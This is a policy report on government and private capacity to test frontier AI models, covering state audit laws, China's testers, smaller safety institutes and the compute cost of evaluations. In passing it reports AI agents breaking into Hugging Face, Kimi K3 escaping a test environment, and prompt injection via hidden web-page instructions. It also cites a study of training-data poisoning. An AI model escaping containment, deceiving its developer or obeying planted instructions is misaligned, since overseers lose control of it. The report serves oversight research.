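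The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security supervises the system, and the state attorney general can sue. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue, while the EU can fine developers 3% or more. The agency charges developers for its costs, which would let it hire experts at the companies' expense, but the act does not set a staff size or budget.

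Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, since it caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing suggests $1 billion in damage. It would probably have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A separate duty on large developers may be more useful for such cases. Every three months, they must normally send the agency a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally before release.

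### New York

An early version of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) would have made large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the final version does not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. Large developers must register with the state before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

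New York is setting up an office for this work in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write its own rules. Those rules could require developers to report or publish more than the act does. As in Illinois, large developers will cover the office's costs.

Two job notices from the New York State Department of Financial Services indicate that the state plans to have at least three managers with specialists under them. The February notice, *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, is for a post managing a team of experts. The August notice, *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026), offers $127,507 to $160,911 a year to manage AI experts and policy staff. It also mentions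 an assistant operations director, but it does not give the total number of staff.

The team may not be complete when the law takes effect. Applications for the August post closed only 15 weeks before that date, and the appointment still needed approval from the state's budget division. The assistant director's duties are to review companies' filings, recommend policy and brief officials. Nothing in the notice suggests that the team will test models itself.

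### California

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general enforces the law. Legislators removed a clause that would have required annual audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

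On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws about the auditors. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as expert in AI risk. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A developer might still want to, because a court could treat the audit as relevant evidence when hearing a claim that the developer's AI caused harm.

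AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody can sell an audit that AB 1405 covers without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

SB 813 came with no appropriation. The agency estimated that AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). That estimate includes software, staff and complaint handling but does not list positions. It was made for an earlier version of the bill and covers auditors of every kind of AI. Even so, a register of auditors could cost the state as much as Congress appropriates for CAISI to test models.

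| Law | Responsible office | Outside audit of frontier developers | Posts and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Fees from developers; no posts or sum in the act |
| New York RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None | Fees from developers; at least three managers planned |
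| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | None | No figure found |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Voluntary | No appropriation |
| California AB 1405 | Government Operations Agency | None, but auditors must register from 2029 | Fees from auditors; early estimate of $5–10 million a year |

New York, which dropped audits, shows the clearest signs of hiring people to oversee frontier developers. Illinois has the strongest audit requirement but may not have anyone able to judge the results.

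### A federal licence for auditors

The draft Great American AI Act would create a similar national system. CAISI would license verification organisations, set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend those that broke them. Every large developer would have to hire one twice a year. These auditors would have a wider task than those in Illinois, because they would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer followed it. They would have access to staff as well as documents.

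Transformer noted that a developer could ignore its auditor's recommendations, since the draft requires only that it have a licensed auditor. But CAISI would see the audit results and could refer cases to the US attorney general. This would give CAISI some of the authority it now lacks but also create a lot of new work for it.

### What the companies have promised

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties. He wanted the government to be able to block a release on safety grounds, as it can with aircraft. Under Anthropic's accompanying proposal, evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review and could publicly disagree with the developer.

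In September Amodei went further and committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. They could observe a model during training, a stage that an annual audit of documents might miss. Embedded evaluators might also have noticed the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in.

But these are promises, and the Associated Press reported in November that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. OpenAI had already limited what outside researchers could study after the Hugging Face break-in. A forecaster should count embedded evaluators as oversight capacity only while the companies keep admitting them, and give them more weight if they publish something a company wanted to keep private.

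### The case for private auditors

Private auditors can avoid many of the limits on government bodies. They can pay market salaries, hire foreign nationals and make job offers without waiting for a budget vote. A law like Illinois's requires developers to pay the full cost of the audit, whereas CAISI's appropriation has not grown.

Private audits could greatly reduce the number of public staff needed. Suppose eight developers each hire ten auditors for three months a year. Together they would pay for the work of 20 full-time specialists. One state official, spending four weeks on each developer's report, could review all eight in 32 weeks.

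Private auditors may also make a law easier to pass. Illinois legislators didn't have to find money for a testing institute, and the largest developers supported the bill. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, backed California's voluntary system partly because it would be flexible and market-based.

### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection to private auditors is that they have a reason to please the companies that pay them. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. California has a similar payment rule for its verification organisations. These rules should prevent the crudest abuses, but a developer in Illinois still chooses its auditor and can switch to a more lenient one the following year.

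Anthropic's June proposal suggests a better arrangement, in which evaluators are paid from government money or a shared fund so that they don't depend on any one developer. Illinois could do this fairly easily because it already plans to divide the agency's costs among the developers. It could add the cost of the audits and assign the auditors itself.

The prospect of a job at the audited company can also influence auditors. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI later therefore has a reason to audit it leniently.

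The objection that auditors may lack access is weaker against the Illinois law than against the voluntary promises, because a developer that blocked an audit would risk a fine. But the law gives auditors a right to the materials they need to check compliance, and a developer could argue that this does not include direct use of an unreleased model. Legislators could settle this by adding a right to the model access that Anthropic has proposed.

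Industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, object that there are hardly any qualified auditors. In their letter opposing AB 1405, they called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked agreed standards and enough resources. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but their objection has merit, and the European Commission faces the same shortage of independent evaluators.

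One reply is that compulsory audits will create the profession, since few people will start an audit firm before they have customers. Illinois has given prospective auditors 18 months from the signing of the law. Accountants and lawyers can also do some of the work, such as checking whether a company held the reviews it promised, but they can't judge whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was any good. Audit firms will need the same kind of experts as CAISI and UK AISI to do that, and if they recruit from those institutes, the government will lose some of the expertise it needs to supervise the firms.

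The hardest objection to answer is that the supervisor may lack the expertise to recognise a bad audit. When SB 813 still proposed a seven-member commission to write standards, the Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the necessary expertise. The final law drops the commission and requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency will gain technical knowledge from these groups, but some of it will come from the companies whose models the auditors will examine.

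Illinois's agency may never see a full audit report. The developer sends it a redacted copy, and even if the agency asks for the report, the act allows the developer to remove trade secrets and security details. Some redaction is reasonable, since a leak could help attackers. But officials can't judge how well the auditors tested a company's defences without seeing how they did it.

A supervisor could repeat some of the audits to check their quality. In the example of eight developers, repeating two audits a year would take five full-time specialists. That is a quarter of the private effort, so the state would still save a lot of work, but the five would need to be about as skilled as the auditors. The best argument for having CAISI license auditors is that it already has people who can test models.

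Private auditing could also weaken the political case for government testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government evaluators have if the largest companies hire their own evaluators. Government evaluators can work with classified information and check the private auditors, but a legislator looking for savings might conclude that the government no longer needs evaluators.

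### Attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. About a week later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026). Illinois then passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition. California state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks (Office of Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

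Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress, known as pre-emption, or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. The Great American AI Act stalled over its limits on state laws, but Transformer reported that its licensing section could return on its own after the November elections. With Democrats in control of Congress from January, a bill that removes state rules without putting strong federal ones in their place has little chance, and Trump could veto one he thinks regulates too much. Congress will most likely pass neither kind of bill in 2027, leaving the state laws in force.

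Illinois has also prepared for federal regulation. Its agency can let developers comply with the state law by following federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as the state's. This would spare companies duplicate audits, but Congress could still expressly override the Illinois law.

The state laws will add little testing capacity before 2028. The main additions to expect in 2027 are New York's small team and anyone Illinois and California hire to prepare. The Illinois audits will more likely than not begin on time, because the law is already in place and Congress would have to act to stop them. Their quality will be hard to judge until the first reports appear, and the agency does not have to publish its own first annual report until January 2029.

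If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal licensing system, that system could produce more auditing than Illinois's law alone, provided that CAISI received enough staff to run it. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, audit firms would lose the only law that requires frontier developers to hire them, and New York's new team might have little left to enforce.

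## China and the smaller national institutes

No Chinese body has clear responsibility for testing frontier models, although at least two test some of them. Japan and Australia followed Britain in setting up a single national institute, but both institutes are small and can only advise. They share testing methods with eight other members of an international network, which does not include China.

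### How China divides the work

The Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI include the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science and state security, the police and the army, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The article compares this with the rivalry among American agencies and concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

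The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) probably has the most authority over AI in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC oversees TC260, a committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team.

In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Other governments had left China out of their network of institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the launch as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organisations. Its Chinese name means "network", and its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University,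 as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure (Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026)). It seems to focus more on bringing experts together than on employing its own testers.

| Body | Role | Part in testing |
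|---|---|---|
| CAC | Regulates the internet, data and AI | Focuses mainly on content and information security |
| Industry ministry | Issues rules on AI agents with the CAC, and runs a database of software flaws | Tests through CAICT, its think tank |
| Science ministry | Has a stake in AI policy | – |
| TC260 | Writes standards | Sets methods for others to use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Builds models with government support | Tests its own and other developers' models |
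| CnAISDA | Links research bodies and represents China abroad | Relies on its members |

### The two main testers

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) has the broadest official test programme. In February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to *AI Safety in China #26* by Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

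CAICT has not yet published results for everything the benchmark covers. Its 2025 results covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. CAICT has also not named the models in its results, so outsiders cannot tell which developer has a problem.

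The Shanghai AI Laboratory may have the stronger technical team. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes its OpenCompass system, which runs hundreds of benchmarks on both open and proprietary models. The laboratory trains large models itself, so its researchers know how training choices affect a model's behaviour, which is hard to learn from outside. But this means the laboratory may have to judge its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that it could demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's approval.

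The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre for security evaluation. The group gives AI safety more attention than its predecessor, which also covered quantum computing. But all five leaders have jobs elsewhere, so the group mostly relies on existing Chinese expertise.

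Two other groups in Beijing study the most extreme risks. Zeng Yi's group at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance has built a benchmark that includes catastrophic and existential risks, and a Tsinghua institute works on international evaluation standards. Concordia AI, which is not a state body, runs its own monitoring platform for frontier risks. In May it reported, in a headline summarising its findings for early 2026, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*).

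Graylin and colleagues give no staff numbers for any of these bodies, so a forecaster can track which risks Chinese institutions publish tests on, but not how many people do the testing.

### Content control and catastrophic risk

China has much more capacity to control what AI systems produce than to test whether they could cause a catastrophe. Its 2023 rules on generative AI created a basis for disclosure before and after release, with a focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material. Regulators also have established procedures for assessing the security of models. Alvin Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference in July 2026, reported that developers already found the rules burdensome. Contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to biological, chemical or nuclear misuse.

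Beijing could redirect some of this capacity. Legal authority would be the easiest part to reuse, because a regulator that already assesses models could also test whether they help users work with pathogens. The staff would be harder to reassign, since someone who can check whether a chatbot avoids a banned political topic can't necessarily judge whether its instructions for growing a virus would work.

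Chinese agencies also have some capacity for ordinary computer security. They showed this in early 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw spread quickly among Chinese users. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a guide for the general public on using it safely. TC260 then drafted a guide to installing, running and removing it. The agencies responded reasonably quickly, but the product was already in use and security staff largely understood its risks.

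Official attention to catastrophic risk has grown steadily. In 2024, TC260's first AI safety framework mentioned the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The third version came out on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control its course.

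Some of this attention has led to more specific rules. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC, the industry ministry and the state economic planner told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. But the AI clause added to the Cybersecurity Law creates no new legal duties, and TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies barely mention frontier risks (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*). A comprehensive AI law is still under study.

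Graylin and Triolo drew different conclusions from the same conference. Graylin thought regulators were unlikely to take up proposals about loss of control, while Triolo thought President Xi Jinping's remarks on safety showed that priorities were changing. Triolo's view of official attention gained support in September, when a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, warned specifically about frontier models escaping test environments and attacking outside systems. Graylin's view still fits the published testing better. Published results for the whole of CAICT's new benchmark would be stronger evidence of capacity than a fourth framework.

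### Seven smaller institutes

A dash in this table marks a gap in the comparison; the government concerned may well have published the figure.

| Country | Founded | Latest budget | Staff | Legal basis | Main task or known work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | – | About 30, including part-time staff (March 2026) | Secretariat inside a government agency; no regulatory powers | Evaluation methods, guides and standards |
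| Singapore | 2024 | – | – | – | Helps lead joint tests |
| South Korea | 2024 | – | – | – | Takes part in joint tests |
| Canada | 2024 | $50 million over five years, probably Canadian dollars (press figure) | – | Within a government department | Takes part in joint tests |
| India | 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| France | 2025 | – | – | – | Takes part in joint tests |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.8 million, then continuing funds from 2029–30 | –; still recruiting in early 2026 | Within the industry department; advisory | Monitoring, testing and advice on AI risks |

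Singapore has more influence than its size suggests, partly because it helps set the research agenda. Its institute's website hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which covers how to assess the risk of losing control of AI and how to build secure testing facilities.

### Australia's new institute

Australia set up its institute, with funding and a head, in a few months. The government announced it in November 2025, placed it in the industry department and appointed Kate Conroy, who had led work on AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, to run it. She plans to address both immediate harms and frontier risks, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre.

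Australia's AI Safety Institute has a modest budget. Official figures in the Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* give A$29.8 million to set it up, with ongoing funding from 2029–30. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports A$29.9 million over four years, with only A$3.5 million in the first financial year, which leaves an average of nearly A$9 million for each of the other three. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in Pearls and Irritations, argues for up to A$100 million a year, more than ten times that average.

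Australia's institute has benefited from belonging to one department, whose minister, Tim Ayres, defended it in the Senate. The promised continuing funding should make it easier to offer long-term jobs. The institute was probably easier to create because it places no duties on companies. It replaced a planned advisory body that many expected to develop mandatory guardrails, so Australia gained some expertise but dropped a possible route to legal authority.

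### Japan's delayed expansion

Japan's institute is nearly two years older than Australia's and has done more. In 2025 it released a free tool for testing AI systems and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic. On 23 December the cabinet approved a plan to double the institute's staff immediately. The prime minister has spoken of expanding it to about 200 people, roughly the size of UK AISI, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

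The expansion had hardly begun by spring. Japan AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists about 30 staff in March, some of them part-time. Three months is too short to call the plan a failure, but the cabinet had asked for immediate growth. Japan AISI's July presentation, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), gives no new headcount.

The institute blames a shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil servants' pay and conditions. It also describes itself as a "virtual organization" with many layers of management. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical bodies take part. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets policy, a steering committee reviews projects, and the secretariat sits inside another agency. Differences in how the participating bodies handle information slow the work further. The institute's executive director, Akiko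 Murakami, is also a senior executive at Sompo, an insurance group.

The small staff also had a wide range of tasks. In March the secretariat had six teams, averaging about five people each. They produced guides on data quality and on appointing a chief AI officer, worked on international standards and supported projects in healthcare and robotics. This work is useful to Japanese companies, but little of it requires examining a frontier model. Developing its own ability to evaluate AI was still one of the institute's future aims. By July it had reorganised into three teams, including one for evaluation and research, which may help.

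Australia's simpler structure should let it hire faster, though it has not yet shown that it can. Japan's institute also built a working team from nothing before it ran short of specialists, and Australia may face the same shortage when it tries to expand.

Japan's report also puts CAISI at about 60 people and UK AISI at about 200. Those numbers fit Transformer's estimate that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and suggest that CAISI is closer to 60 people than to 30.

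### The international network

The institutes' network first met in November 2024, at the initiative of the United States. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Britain coordinates it. India is not a member, although the network met there in February 2026.

In San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the network's purpose also changed, with more emphasis on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. A focus on measurement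 may help keep the members working together, because governments can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability even if they disagree about what to do with the result.

The network ran its first three joint tests before the name change. The first was in November 2024. In the second, published in February 2025, members examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry.

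The same three countries led the third joint testing exercise, published in July 2025, on AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security (Australian Department of Industry, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Only three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

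These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to decide whether a particular model was safe to release. A shared method is useful because two institutes can otherwise get different results just by giving a model different instructions or tools. But a minister who wanted to know whether a model due out next month could attack a power grid would need a separate test.

The United States is not on the participant lists for the second and third exercises. This matters because most of the leading closed models are American, and the American government has the most influence over who sees them before release.

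### Can a small country rely on other countries' testers?

Pooling could save a lot of work. Suppose a thorough test of one frontier model takes eight specialists one month. If ten governments each ran the whole test, they would use 80 person-months. If one government ran it and the other nine each spent one person-month checking its methods and repeating a few results, they would use 17. Each of the nine would still need someone who understood the test, but not a full laboratory.

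Pooling staff saves work only if the leading tester has access to the model and is free to share what it finds. UK AISI had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and pooling staff would not have helped because no other member outside the United States had the model either. A government may also keep the most important cyber results secret, even from friendly countries, if they show how to attack its own systems.

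Access is much easier with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run after release. In August, Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, got past the limits of the test environment during a UK AISI test. A small institute could try to repeat such a test without asking the developer or either government. But it would have to wait for the model's release, and by then anyone who wanted to misuse the model could have it too.

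Some tests also need local knowledge. A British team is unlikely to notice every way that a request in Swahili or Korean can get past a model's safeguards, and a country's own experts know best which old systems its hospitals and power companies still use. If a government wants to restrict a model because of another country's findings, its officials may have to defend those findings in court.

A small country can therefore do without a large testing institute, but it probably needs some testers. Before Australia had an institute, it took part in the second and third joint tests with the help of researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency. A country with no such researchers could still read the results but would have to take them largely on trust.

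## Computing power for government testing

Most tests of frontier models run on the developer's computers. Testers send the model questions or tasks over the internet and pay for its answers unless the developer waives the charge. Governments need their own chips mainly for secret work and for research that involves training models.

### What testers use computing power for

Developers of closed models do not release the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Even a government with the world's largest supercomputer could not run Claude on it unless Anthropic handed over the weights. To test Claude through Anthropic's interface, a government needs only an account and enough money or credits to pay for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

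A developer can also install a closed model on a government machine. According to AIwire, Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has run OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, which is on a classified network. This arrangement suits tests with secret questions, because the questions and answers stay on site. But the developer must trust the government to protect the model's weights.

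Testers need AI chips to run an open-weight model themselves, but they can usually rent them from a cloud company. Owning the chips makes more sense if the test uses classified material.

Simulated networks for long cyber tests run mostly on ordinary servers, which a government can also rent. The model attacking the network may still run in its developer's data centre. The servers have to stay stable through long sessions, and testers have to keep the model off the real internet, which OpenAI's agents reached before they broke into Hugging Face.

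The case for publicly owned chips is strongest for research that trains or alters models, because it can occupy many chips for weeks. UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how an attacker could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. The researchers had to train models because they couldn't study this by sending questions to a finished one. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), credits two British public supercomputers, Baskerville and Isambard-AI.

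Some projects need both supercomputer time and credits from AI companies. For *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the safety group Geodesic Research used the Isambard-AI supercomputer through UK AISI and used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade answers.

### Why tests are getting more expensive

Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens in a cyber test usually raised the cost without changing the result much. Models got stuck or lost track of what they had done, so testers could stop them early. In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million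 tokens.

Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. If going from 5 million to 10 million tokens added four percentage points, the next four points would take another 10 million tokens, and the four after that another 20 million. UK AISI saw the same pattern in its simulated networks, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

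A single run can still be cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's cyber runs averaged about $10 each, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Testing becomes expensive because it takes many runs, since one success or failure may be luck. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 398 tasks outside cyber security. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on its answers and five times without, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. At $10 each, those runs would cost nearly $240,000.

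Longer tasks raise the cost of testing further. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. If cost rose in proportion to the token limit, a limit of 1 billion tokens would raise the average cost of a run from $10 to $200. Running 71 tasks five times each would then cost $71,000 per model instead of about $3,600.

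Limiting tokens to save money can make a dangerous model look safer than it is. UK AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government restricted any model that could reliably do a full day of expert hacking, testing with the smaller budget could lead it to clear a model that it would restrict after testing with the larger one.

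The evidence comes mostly from cyber security, software and mathematics, where a model can check its work and try again. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. METR's results also suggested that the gains may not hold for all software tasks. A test of whether a chatbot knows how to grow a pathogen may therefore continue to need little computing power, while a test of an agent that plans and corrects its own experiments may come to need much more.

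### What one expensive test costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published enough prices to estimate the cost of a demanding test. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which models try to solve 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős by writing proofs that a computer can check. Like some safety tests, it sets long tasks that models mostly fail, though it doesn't measure a danger.

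Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt, so testing one model costs at most $20,400. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Almost every attempt failed and therefore used its full budget, so testing all five models cost about $102,000 at the developers' list prices.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to its setup. Astra eventually solved five problems in total, and all its attempts together cost more than $220,000. Each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit would have cut all of them off. An examiner who stopped after the standard run would have found that the model could solve two problems, not five.

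The table assumes a testing body that examines 12 models a year and runs four tests on each, perhaps one each for biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and manipulation. Each test is assumed to be as large as Epoch AI's. For comparison, CAISI's annual appropriation is $10 million.

| Testing programme | Cost | Share of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one test, one attempt per problem | $20,400 | 0.2% |
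| One model, one test, as many attempts as Epoch AI gave Astra | $220,000 | 2.2% |
| 12 models, four tests each, one attempt per problem | $979,200 | 10% |
| 12 models, four tests each, five attempts per problem | $4.9 million | 49% |
| 12 models, four tests each, as many attempts as Epoch AI gave Astra | $10.6 million | 106% |

The most thorough programme would cost more than CAISI's whole appropriation, even without counting staff. It would take about 12% of UK AISI's annual budget as it stood before the October increase. An institute could spend less by running cheap tests on most models and saving the expensive tests for the few that do unusually well. Many tasks would also cost far less than $300, as UK AISI's cyber tests did. Falling prices per token will lower costs further, though newer models may offset the savings by working productively for longer.

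UK AISI is also trying to predict from short runs how a model would perform with a much larger token budget. If that works, testers could avoid many of the largest runs. Relying on these predictions would be risky for a model close to a dangerous threshold, because newer models have gained more from extra tokens than older ones.

Even a well-funded tester may find less than the developer knows. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. OpenAI may have used a stronger model, more computing power or both.

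### Britain's reserved share

Britain has the clearest public commitment to give its testers computing power. In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government guaranteed UK AISI a dedicated track on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers. The institute decides how to use its capacity without submitting each project to a panel, which is also how it could give computing time to an outside group like Geodesic Research.

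The AI Security Institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing, but that figure is the value of machines it shares with many other users. The roadmap doesn't state the size of the institute's share. A forecaster would learn more from the number of hours the institute can use.

The main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips and can perform more than 21 AI exaflops (21 quintillion AI calculations a second), according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Running without interruption, it would provide about 48 million chip-hours a year. A 5% share for UK AISI would be about 2.4 million chip-hours, equivalent to 272 chips running all year. That would be enough for a good deal of research on small and medium-sized models, but not to train a frontier model.

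Ordinary users can wait about a month for access. UKRI offers them up to 10,000 chip-hours, to use within three months, and may choose partly at random among good applications, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. An open-weight model that needed 16 chips could run for 26 days on such an award, which is enough for a university to check one of the institute's findings. Projects in certain scientific fields can apply for up to 1.4 million hours, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

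UK AISI also competes with other users for time on Isambard-AI. A minister told Parliament in a written answer that more than 350 projects were running on it in January 2026. The Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, has a dedicated track that gives each company it supports up to 1 million GPU hours (the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). Ten companies with the maximum award would use about a fifth of a year's capacity. If demand exceeded capacity, ministers would have to choose between safety research and industrial policy.

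The government plans to raise the AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, to 420 AI exaflops. According to Parallel Parliament, the number of chips at Isambard-AI did not change between July 2025 and April 2026. Zenith, a new machine in Cambridge, has since replaced an older one there and has roughly six times its performance. But *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that the £750 million AI supercomputer the government announced in June is not due until 2030. Most of the planned growth may therefore come too late to help UK AISI in the next two or three years.

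### Public machines in America and Europe

The United States has larger public supercomputers than Britain, but CAISI does not appear to have a published share of any of them. The Energy Department has announced Equinox, which will have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and is due in 2026, and Solstice, which will have 100,000 (the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). The department plans to use them for energy, security and scientific discovery. Even a small share of Solstice would give CAISI more computing power than it could plausibly use for testing.

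The department's ordinary application process is too slow for pre-deployment testing. Its INCITE programme awards 60% of the time on the department's leading supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and chose 75 projects for 2026, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing centre. Federal agencies can apply, but the deadline for access beginning in 2026 was 16 June 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*. A tester who applied on the last day would have waited more than six months, and the developer would probably have released the model by then.

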